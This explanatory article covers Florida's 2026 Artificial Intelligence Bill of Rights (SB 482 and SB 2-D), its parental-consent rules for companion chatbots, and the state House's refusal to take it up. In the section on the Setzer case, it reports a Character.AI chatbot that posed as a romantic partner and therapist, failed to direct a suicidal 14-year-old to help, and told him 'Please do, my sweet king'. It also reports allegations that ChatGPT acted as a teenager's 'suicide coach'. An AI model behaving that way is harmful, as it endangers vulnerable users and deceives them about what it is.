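# Florida's Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights and its defeat in the state House in 2026

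## What the bill was and how Florida makes laws

In 2026 the Florida House of Representatives let an artificial intelligence (AI) bill die without considering it. Governor Ron DeSantis had made the bill a priority, and the state Senate had passed it by 35 votes to 2. The House's presiding officer, Speaker Daniel Perez, had said that he wanted the federal government to deal with AI. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2025), the official history of the bill, records that it "Died in Messages" on 13 March, the last day of the regular session. The phrase means that one chamber passed a bill and sent it to the other, which never took it up. A refiled version died the same way in a special session that began in late April.

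Senate Bill 482 (SB 482), titled "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", would have required chatbots to tell people they are not human and given parents control over their children's use of chatbots designed for companionship. Republicans held the governor's office and both chambers, so the dispute over the bill was largely within one party. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described a Republican divide over whether states should regulate the AI industry.

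### Where the bill came from

DeSantis had hinted at AI legislation for months before he announced it on 4 December 2025 at The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. The Governor's Press Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) lists two proposals. The first would bar utilities from charging residents more to support data centers, the large computing facilities on which AI systems run, and would let local governments refuse to have them. Under the second, the bill of rights, companies would have to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI, let parents read their children's conversations with it, and stop selling information that identifies a person. The bill of rights would also bar government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, and require consent for some uses of a person's name or image. Companies could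 not provide "licensed" therapy through AI, and insurers could not deny claims based solely on an AI system's output.

Megan Garcia of Orlando spoke at the announcement. Her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14 after using a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users customize the character they talk to. Route Fifty's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025) reports that, according to Garcia, the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with him and encouraged him to "come home" to it. "If an adult engaged in this behavior, they would be in jail," she said. DeSantis warned that AI could bring on "an age of darkness and deceit" if the state did not deal with it properly.

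He named no sponsor that day, though he said he had spoken with several senators, some House members and Senate President Ben Albritton, a Republican from Wauchula. Sen. Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, sponsored the Senate bill, SB 482, and filed it on 22 December. Jacksonville Today's *AI ‘Bill of Rights’ proposed in Florida Senate* (2025) described it as a priority of the governor's and noted that President Donald Trump had just issued an executive order against state-by-state regulation of AI. Rep. Alex Rizo, a Republican from Hialeah, sponsored the measure in the House.

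DeSantis returned to the subject on 13 January 2026 in his State of the State address, the governor's speech that opens Florida's yearly legislative session. He told lawmakers that AI could "leave many Americans out of work" while consumers paid for the power that data centers use. He also spoke of "real perils for children and parents", according to *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (Cancel, 2026), and raised the link between chatbots and teenage suicide, according to Keys Weekly's *STATE LEGISLATORS HEAR FROM DESANTIS IN FIRST DAY OF SESSION*. His underlying argument was moral and religious. He said the state had a duty to see that the technology develops in "moral and ethical" ways, and that people made "in the image of God" could not hand over the responsibility to think for themselves. Central Florida Public Media's *In final State of the State, DeSantis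 touts his 'bold agenda'* (2026), which reports those remarks, notes that he gave little detail about any of his priorities.

These reasons covered much more than the bill did. SB 482 had no provision on job losses. Data centers were handled in separate bills, which were still advancing in both chambers after the House had signaled that it would not take up SB 482, according to WPTV's *Florida AI 'Bill of Rights' appears unlikely to pass this year*. The version that senators took up in April also did not include the governor's items on therapy and insurance claims. The governor's argument and the bill's text matched most closely on the danger to children. Among other things, the bill would have required a chatbot service to alert a consenting parent when a child expressed a wish to self-harm, a rule that closely fits the Setzer case.

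### What the bill would have done

The fullest official account is the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which Senate staff wrote for the refiled version, SB 2-D. WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reports that Albritton had said the refiled text would be identical to the first. The bill would have barred companion chatbot services from giving accounts to minors without a parent's consent, and required them to give consenting parents the means to supervise those accounts. Anyone making a bot available to people in Florida would have had to tell users regularly that they were not talking with a human. AI companies could not have sold or disclosed users' personal information without first removing anything linking it to a particular person. Other sections dealt with AI-made likenesses in advertising, AI teaching tools in schools, and public contracts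 with AI suppliers that have ties to China and six other countries. The bill also listed twelve rights. The Department of Legal Affairs, headed by Attorney General James Uthmeier, would have been mainly responsible for enforcing the consumer provisions, and the law would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

Much of this depends on what counts as a chatbot. In ordinary use, a chatbot is a computer program that simulates conversation. A person types or speaks, and the program answers in everyday language. Early chatbots mostly followed scripts. Current ones such as ChatGPT rely on generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large amounts of material and uses them to compose new text. They can reply fluently to almost anything, and their replies can seem personal.

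A companion chatbot is one that can act as a friend, confidant or partner. The bill defined it as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It does this by remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a continuing dialogue fitted to that user. For example, if a girl tells a program on Sunday that she has quarreled with her best friend, the program might ask on Tuesday, unprompted, whether she still feels hurt. The definition excluded chatbots that shops use only for customer service, AI teaching tools, some voice-activated speakers, and some chatbots in video games and theme parks.

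The bill distinguished companion chatbots from the broader category of "bots", which it defined as automated online applications whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not those of a natural person. The duty to tell users that no human is answering would have applied to bots in general, while the rules on parental consent would have applied only to companion chatbots. A customer-service program could therefore have been required to give the notice but not to get parental consent. *Mind the Gap*, a commentary by Martinez on the *University of Miami Law Review*'s site, describes companion chatbot platforms as "AI systems with conversational interfaces", which is too broad because it would cover nearly every chatbot.

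The bill set stricter rules for companion chatbots because users can become attached to them. The Florida Senate's analysts wrote that these systems generally communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead users, especially children and teenagers, to trust them and form relationships with them. Leek went further on the Senate floor, describing an "inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain a relationship that the user believes is real.

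### The Florida laws it built on

SB 482 built on earlier Florida technology laws. In 2023 the Legislature passed the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, which gives consumers some control over the personal data that certain very large companies hold and sets rules for how those companies handle data after removing people's identities from it. A 2024 law requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something they never did, if the maker meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Another 2024 law, which two technology trade groups are challenging in federal court, bars children under 14 from holding social media accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15.

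The bill borrows most from the social media law. Like that law, its chatbot section would have required companies to refuse or close a young person's account unless a parent agreed, and to delete the personal information tied to any account they closed. It would also have required a parent's consent for every minor, including 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the social media law does not restrict.

### How a bill becomes law in Florida

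The Florida Legislature has a 40-member Senate and a 120-member House of Representatives, and a bill must pass both. A legislator files a bill in their own chamber, and the presiding officer there refers it to one or more committees, small groups of members who study bills on a particular subject. In the Senate, SB 482 was referred first to Commerce and Tourism and then to Appropriations, which handles spending. A committee may approve a bill, amend it or replace it with a rewritten version called a "committee substitute", marked in official records by the letters CS before the bill number. If a committee doesn't act on a bill, it goes no further.

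A bill that passes its committees can go before the full chamber, where ordinary legislation needs a majority. The bill must be read on three separate days unless two-thirds of the members voting waive this rule, according to the Florida Senate's *Glossary*. If the bill passes, it goes to the other chamber with a formal message stating what action the first chamber took, and the process starts again. The Florida Legislature's *How an Idea Becomes a Law* explains that a bill can go back and forth until the chambers agree. Only a bill that both have passed in identical form goes to the governor, who may sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

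To save time, members often file companion bills, which have substantially the same text in each chamber, so that committees in both can work at once. Rizo's bill was meant to be the House companion to SB 482, but he told WPTV before the Senate voted that it was "not going to be heard".

A bill has little time to pass because the regular session lasts only sixty days. The session begins in January in even-numbered years and in March in odd-numbered ones, and extending it takes a three-fifths vote of each chamber. A calendar that the Florida Senate (2026) issued in January gives 13 March as the sixtieth day. The Senate took two months to pass SB 482, which reached the House on 5 March, with eight days left. A bill that does not pass does not carry over to the next session, so a sponsor who wants to try again must file it under a new number. SB 482 came back in April as SB 2-D, introduced by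 Sen. Jason Brodeur, who held the Senate's second-ranking post as President Pro Tempore.

Normally, none of these steps happens in the House against the Speaker's wishes. The majority party picks the Speaker, and the full House elects that person for two years. The Speaker refers bills to committees, chooses the committees' chairs and determines all business before the House, according to the guide *How the Legislative Process Works*. Ed Benton, a political scientist at the University of South Florida, says in WUSF's *You asked, we answered* (2025) that the two presiding officers have "absolute authority" over which bills come up from the calendar on a given day. That slightly overstates the Speaker's formal power, because the members elect the Speaker and adopt the House's rules, so a determined majority could presumably take some of this power back. But members would have to defy their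 own leader to do so, and those who chair committees owe him their posts.

To pass, SB 482 needed majorities in both chambers to approve the same text within sixty days, but Perez could stop it by taking no action. The House never held a roll call on the bill, so nobody knows how it would have voted. The Senate's 35 to 2 vote might suggest an easy majority in the House too, but Fentrice Driskell, the leader of the House Democrats, shared some of Perez's doubts about separate state rules.

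A governor has few ways to break such a deadlock. He can lobby members, and Benton recalls several Florida governors who warned lawmakers early in a session that they would veto a bill in its current form. But a veto threat is a way to stop legislation, and DeSantis wanted a bill passed. For that, the most he could do was bargain over other matters or call the Legislature back.

Article III of the state constitution, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the governor convene a special session by a proclamation stating its purpose. The session may last up to twenty days, and lawmakers may take up only the subjects the governor sets, unless two-thirds of each chamber's members agree to add another. Each chamber still follows its own rules under its own presiding officer and may adjourn on its own motion. DeSantis could therefore call the House into session and put AI on the agenda, but it was still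 up to Perez whether members voted on it.

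## How the Senate passed the bill twice and the House refused it twice

House leaders had settled their position on state AI laws before Leek filed SB 482. Perez devoted the week of 8 December 2025 to AI, with 14 study-only committee hearings on its uses in fields such as agriculture, education, health and criminal justice. House members thought that policy should come from Washington, according to Florida Phoenix's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). That Monday, Trump promised an executive order creating "only One Rulebook" for AI, and DeSantis replied on X that such an order could not override a state legislature.

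That month, Perez said that states should stay out of national technology policy and that "the House stands with the president" in seeing technology as a national security issue. News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation* reports that he also said he was open to a conversation about AI, "the good, the bad, and the ugly". Albritton, the Senate president, supported the governor's position but wanted to read Trump's order before acting. Trump signed it on 11 December. It did not cancel any state law, and the Senate went ahead.

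### Through the Senate

Albritton sent the bill to two committees on 7 January. Commerce and Tourism approved it as filed, 10 to 0, on 21 January. Early opposition came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a national trade group for technology companies, which wrote to senators against the bill that month. Tom Mann, its state policy manager, said the measure "increases compliance burdens without delivering clear safety benefits", according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026).

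Before the bill's second hearing, Leek filed an amendment on 16 February to replace its whole text, then filed a different replacement the next day. Appropriations adopted the later version on 18 February, 18 to 0. The Florida Senate's *Committee Vote Record* (2026) lists 17 roll-call votes and a later one from Sen. Garcia. Sen. Erin Grall, a Vero Beach Republican who later became the bill's main critic in the Senate, voted yes. Leek told the committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you," according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

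The full Senate was then due to debate the bill on 25 February. Senators postponed the debate that day and again on 26 February. The Florida Senate's official history gives no reason, but bargaining over the school section probably accounts for at least part of the delay. According to the list of amendments, Grall filed a proposal on that section on the morning of 25 February, and Leek filed his answer on 3 March.

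The Senate took up the bill on the evening of 4 March. Senators adopted one amendment at 6:06 and another at 6:20, then passed the bill at 6:22 by 35 votes to 2.

Leek proposed both amendments. The first, in the Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment* (2026), loosened the bill's limits on selling or disclosing users' personal information by allowing whatever was "specifically authorized by federal law". The second replaced Grall's proposal with Leek's text on AI teaching tools, which limited their use before sixth grade and let parents opt their children out. Caputo (2026) reported in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* that an amendment approved that day also gave companies a 45-day "cure period" to fix violations before facing a penalty. Neither adopted amendment contains a cure period, so it must have entered the bill earlier.

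Grall voted no because the bill let parents opt their children out of AI teaching tools in schools, rather than requiring schools to get a parent's permission first, as she had proposed. She argued that busy parents could overlook an opt-out and that AI calls for a higher level of consent than other school materials. Leek answered that an opt-in rule could hurt pupils with disabilities and those learning English, who already use AI in school, if their parents were not paying attention. Russon (2026), in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*, describes Leek's opt-out as a compromise with Grall.

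The other no vote came from Sen. Don Gaetz, a Republican from the Panhandle. Neither Russon nor WUSF gives his reason. Grall, whose Senate vote against the bill is the only one explained, thought it too weak, which was not the House leadership's argument.

### How the House stopped it

Rizo had filed the House companion, HB 1395, on 9 January, with text identical to Leek's original. Six days later, Perez sent it to four committees: Information Technology Budget & Policy, Civil Justice & Claims, State Affairs, and Commerce. News Service of Florida notes that a referral to four committees has historically been a sign that leaders oppose a bill. All four would have had to approve HB 1395 before the session ended on 13 March, but it never got a hearing in the first. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, wrote in February that Perez had "sent the bill through four committees", which wrongly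 suggests that the committees had approved it.

Perez was less final in public at first. In the week of the Appropriations vote, he told reporters that the federal government should deal with AI and that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". But he also said the House might keep looking at AI and data centers before the session ended, adding, "I wouldn't say it's a never," according to ClickOrlando's *‘Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights’ frozen in Florida House* (2026). Local 10 quotes him as saying that Florida had not managed to get "even old-school tech" right.

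Within about a week, Rizo was saying publicly that his bill would not be heard, though his explanation differed somewhat from the Speaker's. He told WPTV that Perez thought there were "some tweaks that could be made", especially on students in schools and possibly in colleges, and that the bill was not yet ready to be heard. Driskell, the House Democratic leader, argued against state rules in general, saying that regulating AI state by state would create "a patchwork nationally" that could stifle the technology's growth.

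On 4 March, a few hours before the Senate voted, Perez settled the matter by telling reporters that the White House and the House were "on the same page" and that AI policy should pass at the national level. Caputo also quotes him as saying, in answer to a question about a vaccine bill, that a bill that had not moved in the House would not come up "at this time". The remark applied equally well to HB 1395, but the reasoning was circular because Perez largely controlled which bills moved.

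SB 482 reached the House the next day. The House can pass a Senate bill even if its own companion bill has stalled, but Perez left SB 482 untouched for the eight days until the session ended. Because the House never voted on the bill, no member had to go on record against parental controls for chatbots.

Several related bills failed at the same time. SB 7030, a linked bill on public records from investigations under the proposed law, died in messages. HB 659, a separate bill on companion chatbots by Rep. Hunschofsky, a Democrat, was referred to three House committees but never got past the first, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 659* (2025). In the Senate, Sen. Burton's SB 1344, also on companion chatbots, died in Commerce and Tourism, the committee that had approved Leek's bill. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* marks Hunschofsky's HB 281, on the use of AI in therapy, as failed.

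Data centers were the big exception. The Senate passed SB 484, which addressed how very large data centers affect other customers' electricity and water, and the House moved a similar bill, HB 1007, through its committees. According to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026), the Legislature approved a measure in the regular session that in part requires companies planning such centers to pay for their own electric and water utilities. Lawmakers had now acted on one of the two AI proposals DeSantis announced in December.

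### The April special session

The governor's next chance was a special session he had called in January to redraw Florida's congressional districts, due to start on 20 April. Leek told WPTV in March that he hoped to see AI added to a special session's agenda, though he had no control over it. On 15 April DeSantis added an AI bill of rights and "medical freedom", meaning wider exemptions from school vaccine requirements, to the agenda and moved the session to 28 April through 1 May. In the new proclamation, DeSantis (2026) wrote that AI platforms "have caused harm to individuals and to society".

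Perez did not sound persuaded on 19 April, when he said on a television program that neither Trump's order nor proposed federal legislation contained a mandate for states to have "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", as Caputo reported the next day. Three days after the program, DeSantis said at a press conference in Jacksonville that voters would ask House members why they were "siding with big tech against the people of this state". Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) describes the remarks as an attempt to pressure the House. According to the Miami Herald's *Florida lawmakers return to tackle AI regulation amid pressure from DeSantis* (2026), Albritton told senators in a memo that they would take up and pass the AI bill. Brodeur filed it as SB 2-D on 24 April.

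An hour before the session opened on 28 April, DeSantis released a 30-second video about AI and child abuse. It called technology billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and asked whether lawmakers would vote for the public or for the billionaires. Within minutes of the session's opening, Perez told members that nobody in the House had filed a bill on AI or vaccines before it began. "Consequently, we will not be taking up those issues," he said. The House would vote on the new congressional map the next day and go home, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026).

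The Senate passed SB 2-D that day anyway, 37 to 1, after withdrawing it from the Rules Committee and skipping the hearing set for that afternoon. "Artificial intelligence may be new, but this bill is not," Brodeur said on the floor (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Senators also passed an accompanying public records bill, SB 4-D, 33 to 4.

Grall cast the only no vote, so Gaetz had either changed his mind or not voted. Her objections had grown since March. Besides the school opt-out, she objected that the bill gave people no right to sue companies themselves, known as a private cause of action. Lawmakers had "lulled parents into believing that we are actually protecting children when we are not", she said. WGCU reports that she also called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill, which DeSantis had shared that morning, portrayed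 opponents as Epstein sympathizers.

SB 482 had died in messages, but the House received SB 2-D on 28 April and sent it to the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, the same panel that had never heard HB 1395. The bill died there the next day, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

Perez's procedural ground, the lack of a House bill, explains little. The House did not need its own bill, because the Senate's arrived that same day, with three days of the session left. In the regular session, a House member had filed a bill on time and with the governor's support, and it got no hearing. Rizo did not refile, and no other member filed a bill either. They may have thought it pointless because the Speaker's position was so well known.

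DeSantis made the same point on X, writing that voters had elected Republicans to protect them from "both the Big Tech cartel and the medical industrial complex", but that not one Republican House member "could even be bothered to file a bill". He called this "typical political shenanigans" in a post that *'Political Shenanigans'* (Costeines, 2026) quotes at greater length. He added that it would be interesting to see them campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

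Perez explained the decision more fully to reporters after the floor session. He said DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children, but Trump had made AI a federal matter, and it was "bigger than just one state or one part of the country". He expected Congress to act soon. Garrison, then in line to be the next Speaker, stood beside him, and one of the two said it was "our hope and expectation" that the federal government would take the lead. WGCU attributes the line to Garrison. Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* attributes it to Perez and reports that he went on to say the state would have to do what it had to do if Congress did not act. Garrison became Speaker in November and urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency, according to Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026), *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts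 new term*.

Brodeur called his bill "probably dead" for now. In *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026), a Florida Republican operative said the governor's remaining options were to keep calling special sessions, rally voters against House members, or wait until November, when Perez would no longer be Speaker.

### Why the House refused

The explanation with the most evidence is Perez's own, that AI rules should come from Washington and that Florida should not get in Trump's way. He gave it in December, before Leek filed the bill, and repeated it in February, March and April. His communications director, Amelia Angleton, was blunter, telling The Daily Signal that states "should not interfere with President Trump's ability to lead". The New York Times also concluded that House Republicans refused the bill because of Trump, in an article that Currier quotes on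 a copyright blog.

It is harder to tell how much Perez was acting on his own view and how much he was yielding to pressure. The Daily Signal's sources said the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. A White House official did not directly address the contact but said that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and that "any reporting otherwise is fatally flawed".

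Events in Utah make the report more plausible. The White House sent a Utah lawmaker a letter calling his AI safety bill "unfixable", and the bill died. An advocate in Utah blamed the letter, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that week to protest such interventions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) described the same tension in other Republican states, using Florida as its example.

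But White House pressure does not explain why Perez first opposed the bill. A source close to House leadership told The Daily Signal that he had opposed it before hearing from the White House. Someone close to the leadership would want to say so, but Perez's remarks in December support the claim. At most, the contact may have hardened his view. Between mid-February and 4 March he went from "I wouldn't say it's a never" to a plain refusal, but the session was also running out, which would have had the same effect.

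Rizo's account, that the text needed work, is weaker. The bill did have critics on both sides. Grall thought it gave parents too little, and the CCIA complained of vague definitions (The Capitolist, *Tech Trade Group Raises Concerns Over Florida AI Bill of Rights*, 2026). But legislators fix faulty bills in committee, and the House held no hearing at which anyone could have proposed a change. The Senate rewrote its school section about a week after Rizo singled out the provisions on students, but the House did not change its position. If the wording of Rizo's bill had been the obstacle, House leaders could have worked from Hunschofsky's HB 659, which took its own approach to companion chatbots, but they gave that bill no hearing either.

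Perez may well have told Rizo what Rizo says he did, since it would have been kinder than telling a sponsor that no version of his bill was welcome. Perez also worried more generally about legislating in haste. FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update* (2026) quotes his December memo on AI week, in which he warned that with social media, "short-term legislative choices can have serious long-term consequences". That is an argument for caution about any state AI law, and it fits his public position better than it fits a list of tweaks.

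### The feud between Perez and DeSantis

Many reporters described the refusal as part of a long quarrel between DeSantis and Perez. For most of DeSantis's first six years as governor, the House gave him nearly everything he asked for. Perez ended that when he became Speaker, vowing that the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp", and the two men clashed over immigration, the budget and property taxes. Term limits also required DeSantis to leave office in January 2027, so he had less and less to offer legislators or threaten them with. By April his clout had "all but evaporated", according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026).

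The dates also fit this explanation. Perez made his December statements before the bill existed but after DeSantis announced his plan on 4 December, so his view may have been influenced by whose plan it was. On 28 April he turned down two of the governor's priorities in one sentence, and Trump's wish for a single AI rulebook does not explain why he rejected the one on vaccine exemptions.

Still, Perez did not reject everything DeSantis proposed, which suggests that he was not acting out of spite. The House agreed to data center legislation, the other half of the governor's AI agenda. In April it took up redistricting, the original purpose of his special session, the day after DeSantis unveiled a map that was likely to gain Republicans four seats in Congress. Perez had his own objection to the vaccine bill, saying he was "uncomfortable" with unvaccinated children in school. That bill was also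 much less popular with senators, who had passed it by only 23 to 15 in the regular session and chose not to advance it on 28 April.

The data center law also tests the explanation that the House refused the bill because of Trump. *Bloomberg Government's Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* describes Florida's approach as differing from the White House's, so the House did not simply do whatever Trump wanted. But Trump had himself promoted a pledge by large technology companies to supply their own electricity for data center projects. A law about who pays for power and water also conflicted much less directly with his demand for one set of AI rules than a law telling chatbot companies how to run their products.

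The feud probably mattered most because it left Perez with little to lose by refusing the bill. A Speaker on good terms with a powerful governor might have let a popular bill through despite his doubts, or traded it for something he wanted, but Perez had no such incentive. Caputo also points to the bad relationship between the House and the Senate, which were so far apart in March that budget talks had barely progressed. That would have made a late compromise harder, although the two chambers did agree on data centers.

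### Lobbying and campaign money

DeSantis's charge that the House was siding with "Big Tech" implies that the industry got the result through money or persuasion. Companies did lobby against the bill. The CCIA opposed it in January and again in April, and Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, declared its opposition in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). But the CCIA addressed its January letter to the Senate, which then passed the bill almost unanimously. Perez's argument about a patchwork of state laws resembles the industry's, but Trump and Driskell made it too, so the resemblance does not show who persuaded whom.

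The campaign money in the news reports supported someone outside the Legislature, U.S. Rep. Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor. It came from Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Donalds win. On 4 March, the day of the Senate vote, it gave $3 million to a committee called American Mission Florida, which bought television advertisements for him, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). In April, WGCU (2026) reported that the committee had received no other funding.

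The date is probably a coincidence, since NBC News had reported the pledge about a month earlier. Donalds had no vote in the Florida House and no control over its agenda, and he did not clearly oppose the bill. He endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires, but he also supported DeSantis's view that states need to protect children from AI. By August, Public First Action, a rival group that wants stronger AI safety rules and has backing from Anthropic's chief executive, was also spending millions on him, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026).

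None of these reports traces industry money to Perez, Garrison or a House committee chair. Any contributions to them would appear in Florida's campaign finance filings, and without such evidence DeSantis's charge is unproven. The industry may have had more influence through Washington. Rep. Anna Eskamani, an Orlando Democrat who supported state regulation, blamed federal inaction partly on "the influence of these tech companies and the White House", and an administration official told The Daily Signal that the White House science office opposes state AI laws because it believes they harm technology companies. If so, the companies did not need to win over Perez separately, because he deferred to a president who shared their view.

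The closest to a direct link is one sentence by Mitchell, who reported on 28 April that Leading the Future had endorsed Perez the week before. No other report on the session mentions the endorsement. Even if she is right, it cannot explain a position Perez took in December, though it could have been a reward for that position.

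## Parental consent and controls for companion chatbots

Leek opened the Senate debate on 4 March by quoting a chatbot's message to Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Orlando. "Come home, my sweet king," he told senators, as Russon reports. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, had spoken when DeSantis announced the bill. Setzer's case is a good test of how much the bill's rules on children and companion chatbots could have done.

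### The Setzer case

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. The defendants included Google, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI) and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), accused them of wrongful death, negligence and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the consumer law the state would have used to enforce SB 482. Google was connected to the case through the founders, who had worked there before starting Character.AI. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

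On 16 September 2025, Garcia told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She said he confided suicidal thoughts to it, but it never advised him to talk to a human, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. On his last night, he asked the chatbot what it would think if he could come home to it right then. It answered, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia found him minutes later. Leek's account on the Florida Senate floor combined that reply with an earlier message.

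Garcia had still not seen everything her son wrote that night. Her lawyers had reviewed his final messages, but Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets and would not let her read them. She told the senators that no company should be able to claim a dead child's final messages as its property, and asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

The suit ended without a trial. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 shows Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit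 linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, and a court would have had to separate that from the chatbot's effect on him. The argument for the bill's alerts does not depend on the cause, because a parent would want to know that a child was talking about suicide whatever had prompted it. A bereaved parent could already bring claims under Florida law, as Garcia did, although hers were never tested at trial. SB 482 would have added a duty to involve a parent before any harm occurred.

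### Which chatbots the rules covered

The bill as filed loosely defined a companion chatbot as any AI system able to meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and keeping up a relationship across several conversations. Most modern chatbots are anthropomorphic, or human-like. The Appropriations Committee replaced this wording with three more specific abilities: memory, unprompted emotional questions and a sustained personal dialogue. The version the Florida Senate passed, *CS for SB 482* (2026), kept them and specified that the questions must "go beyond a direct response" to what the user wrote.

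The definition joins the three abilities with "and", so on an ordinary reading a system must have all of them. It would therefore exclude a program that keeps no memory of a conversation after it ends, even if its replies are affectionate, and a program that stores every conversation but never asks how the user feels.

The bill then excluded several kinds of system, most of them only on conditions.

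| Excluded system | Condition |
|---|---|
| Customer service chatbots | Serve no other purpose |
| Business tools | Serve only purposes such as internal operations, productivity, research or technical assistance |
| Chatbots in video games and theme parks | Keep to the game or park, and do not discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual material harmful to minors |
| Smart speakers | Stand alone, do not sustain a relationship across conversations, and do not produce replies likely to stir emotion |
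| AI teaching tools | Have no design, marketing or settings aimed at friendship or a student's social needs |

These conditions would, for example, stop a company from escaping the rules by putting a virtual girlfriend inside a simple video game, because her conversation would soon stray from the game. The exclusion for theme parks was a late addition. A task force of Florida lawyers reviewed the filed bill in January. Its notes, published by the Florida Bar's Business Law Section as *SB 482*, list exclusions for video games and speakers but none for parks. The theme park exclusion would have helped only large parks, since state law defines a theme park as having at least 25 acres and a million visitors a year.

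ChatGPT is harder to classify. People use it as a general assistant for homework, recipes and computer code, but also to talk about their lives. It can remember past conversations if the user leaves that feature on, and it can keep up a personal dialogue for months. It is less clear whether ChatGPT asks unprompted emotional questions, because it mostly responds to what the user writes. Suppose a boy asks for help with a chemistry test and the reply ends by asking whether worry about the test is keeping him awake. He prompted the reply, but the question goes beyond the help he asked for.

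ChatGPT with its memory on probably falls within the definition. The test is what a system is "capable of", so it does not matter that OpenAI sells the product as an assistant. The business exclusion would not apply, because it covers only chatbots with no other use. But a company could have reasonably argued otherwise, and its argument would have been stronger if it had switched off memory for minors or trained the system not to ask about feelings.

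Sen. Burton's rival bill, SB 1344, took the opposite approach, with a definition that the Florida Bar's Business Law Section calls "purpose-based". It covered systems that exist primarily to simulate emotional interaction. Such a definition gives companies more certainty and would probably leave ChatGPT out. But a teenager can become attached to a chatbot that wasn't designed for emotional interaction. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. If the family is right, a law limited to purpose-built companions would not have covered his case.

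The bill regulated accounts on any platform where a user could engage with a companion chatbot, and it did not separate companionship from the platform's other uses. If ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot under the broader definition, a parent who refused consent would also have cut off the account their child used for algebra.

### Consent and the five controls

The bill's central rule would have barred anyone under 18 from holding an account without the consent of a parent or guardian. It would also have covered minors who had not formally signed up but whom the platform tracked by a unique identifier. The rule applied only if the platform knew, or had reason to believe, that the person was a Florida resident. The bill defined a resident as someone who had lived in the state for more than six of the past twelve months, so it would not have protected a child who had just moved there.

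A parent who consented would have gained five powers. The platform had to let that parent:

- receive copies of all past and present conversations between the child and the chatbot;
- limit how long the child could use the chatbot each day;
- choose the days of the week and times of day when the child could use it;
- disable contact between the child and other users of the platform; and
- receive "timely notifications" if the child told the chatbot of a desire or intent to harm themselves or others.

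The Florida Bar's Business Law Section compared the bill with laws in California and New York and found that only the Florida bill would have required parental consent and let parents receive copies of every conversation.

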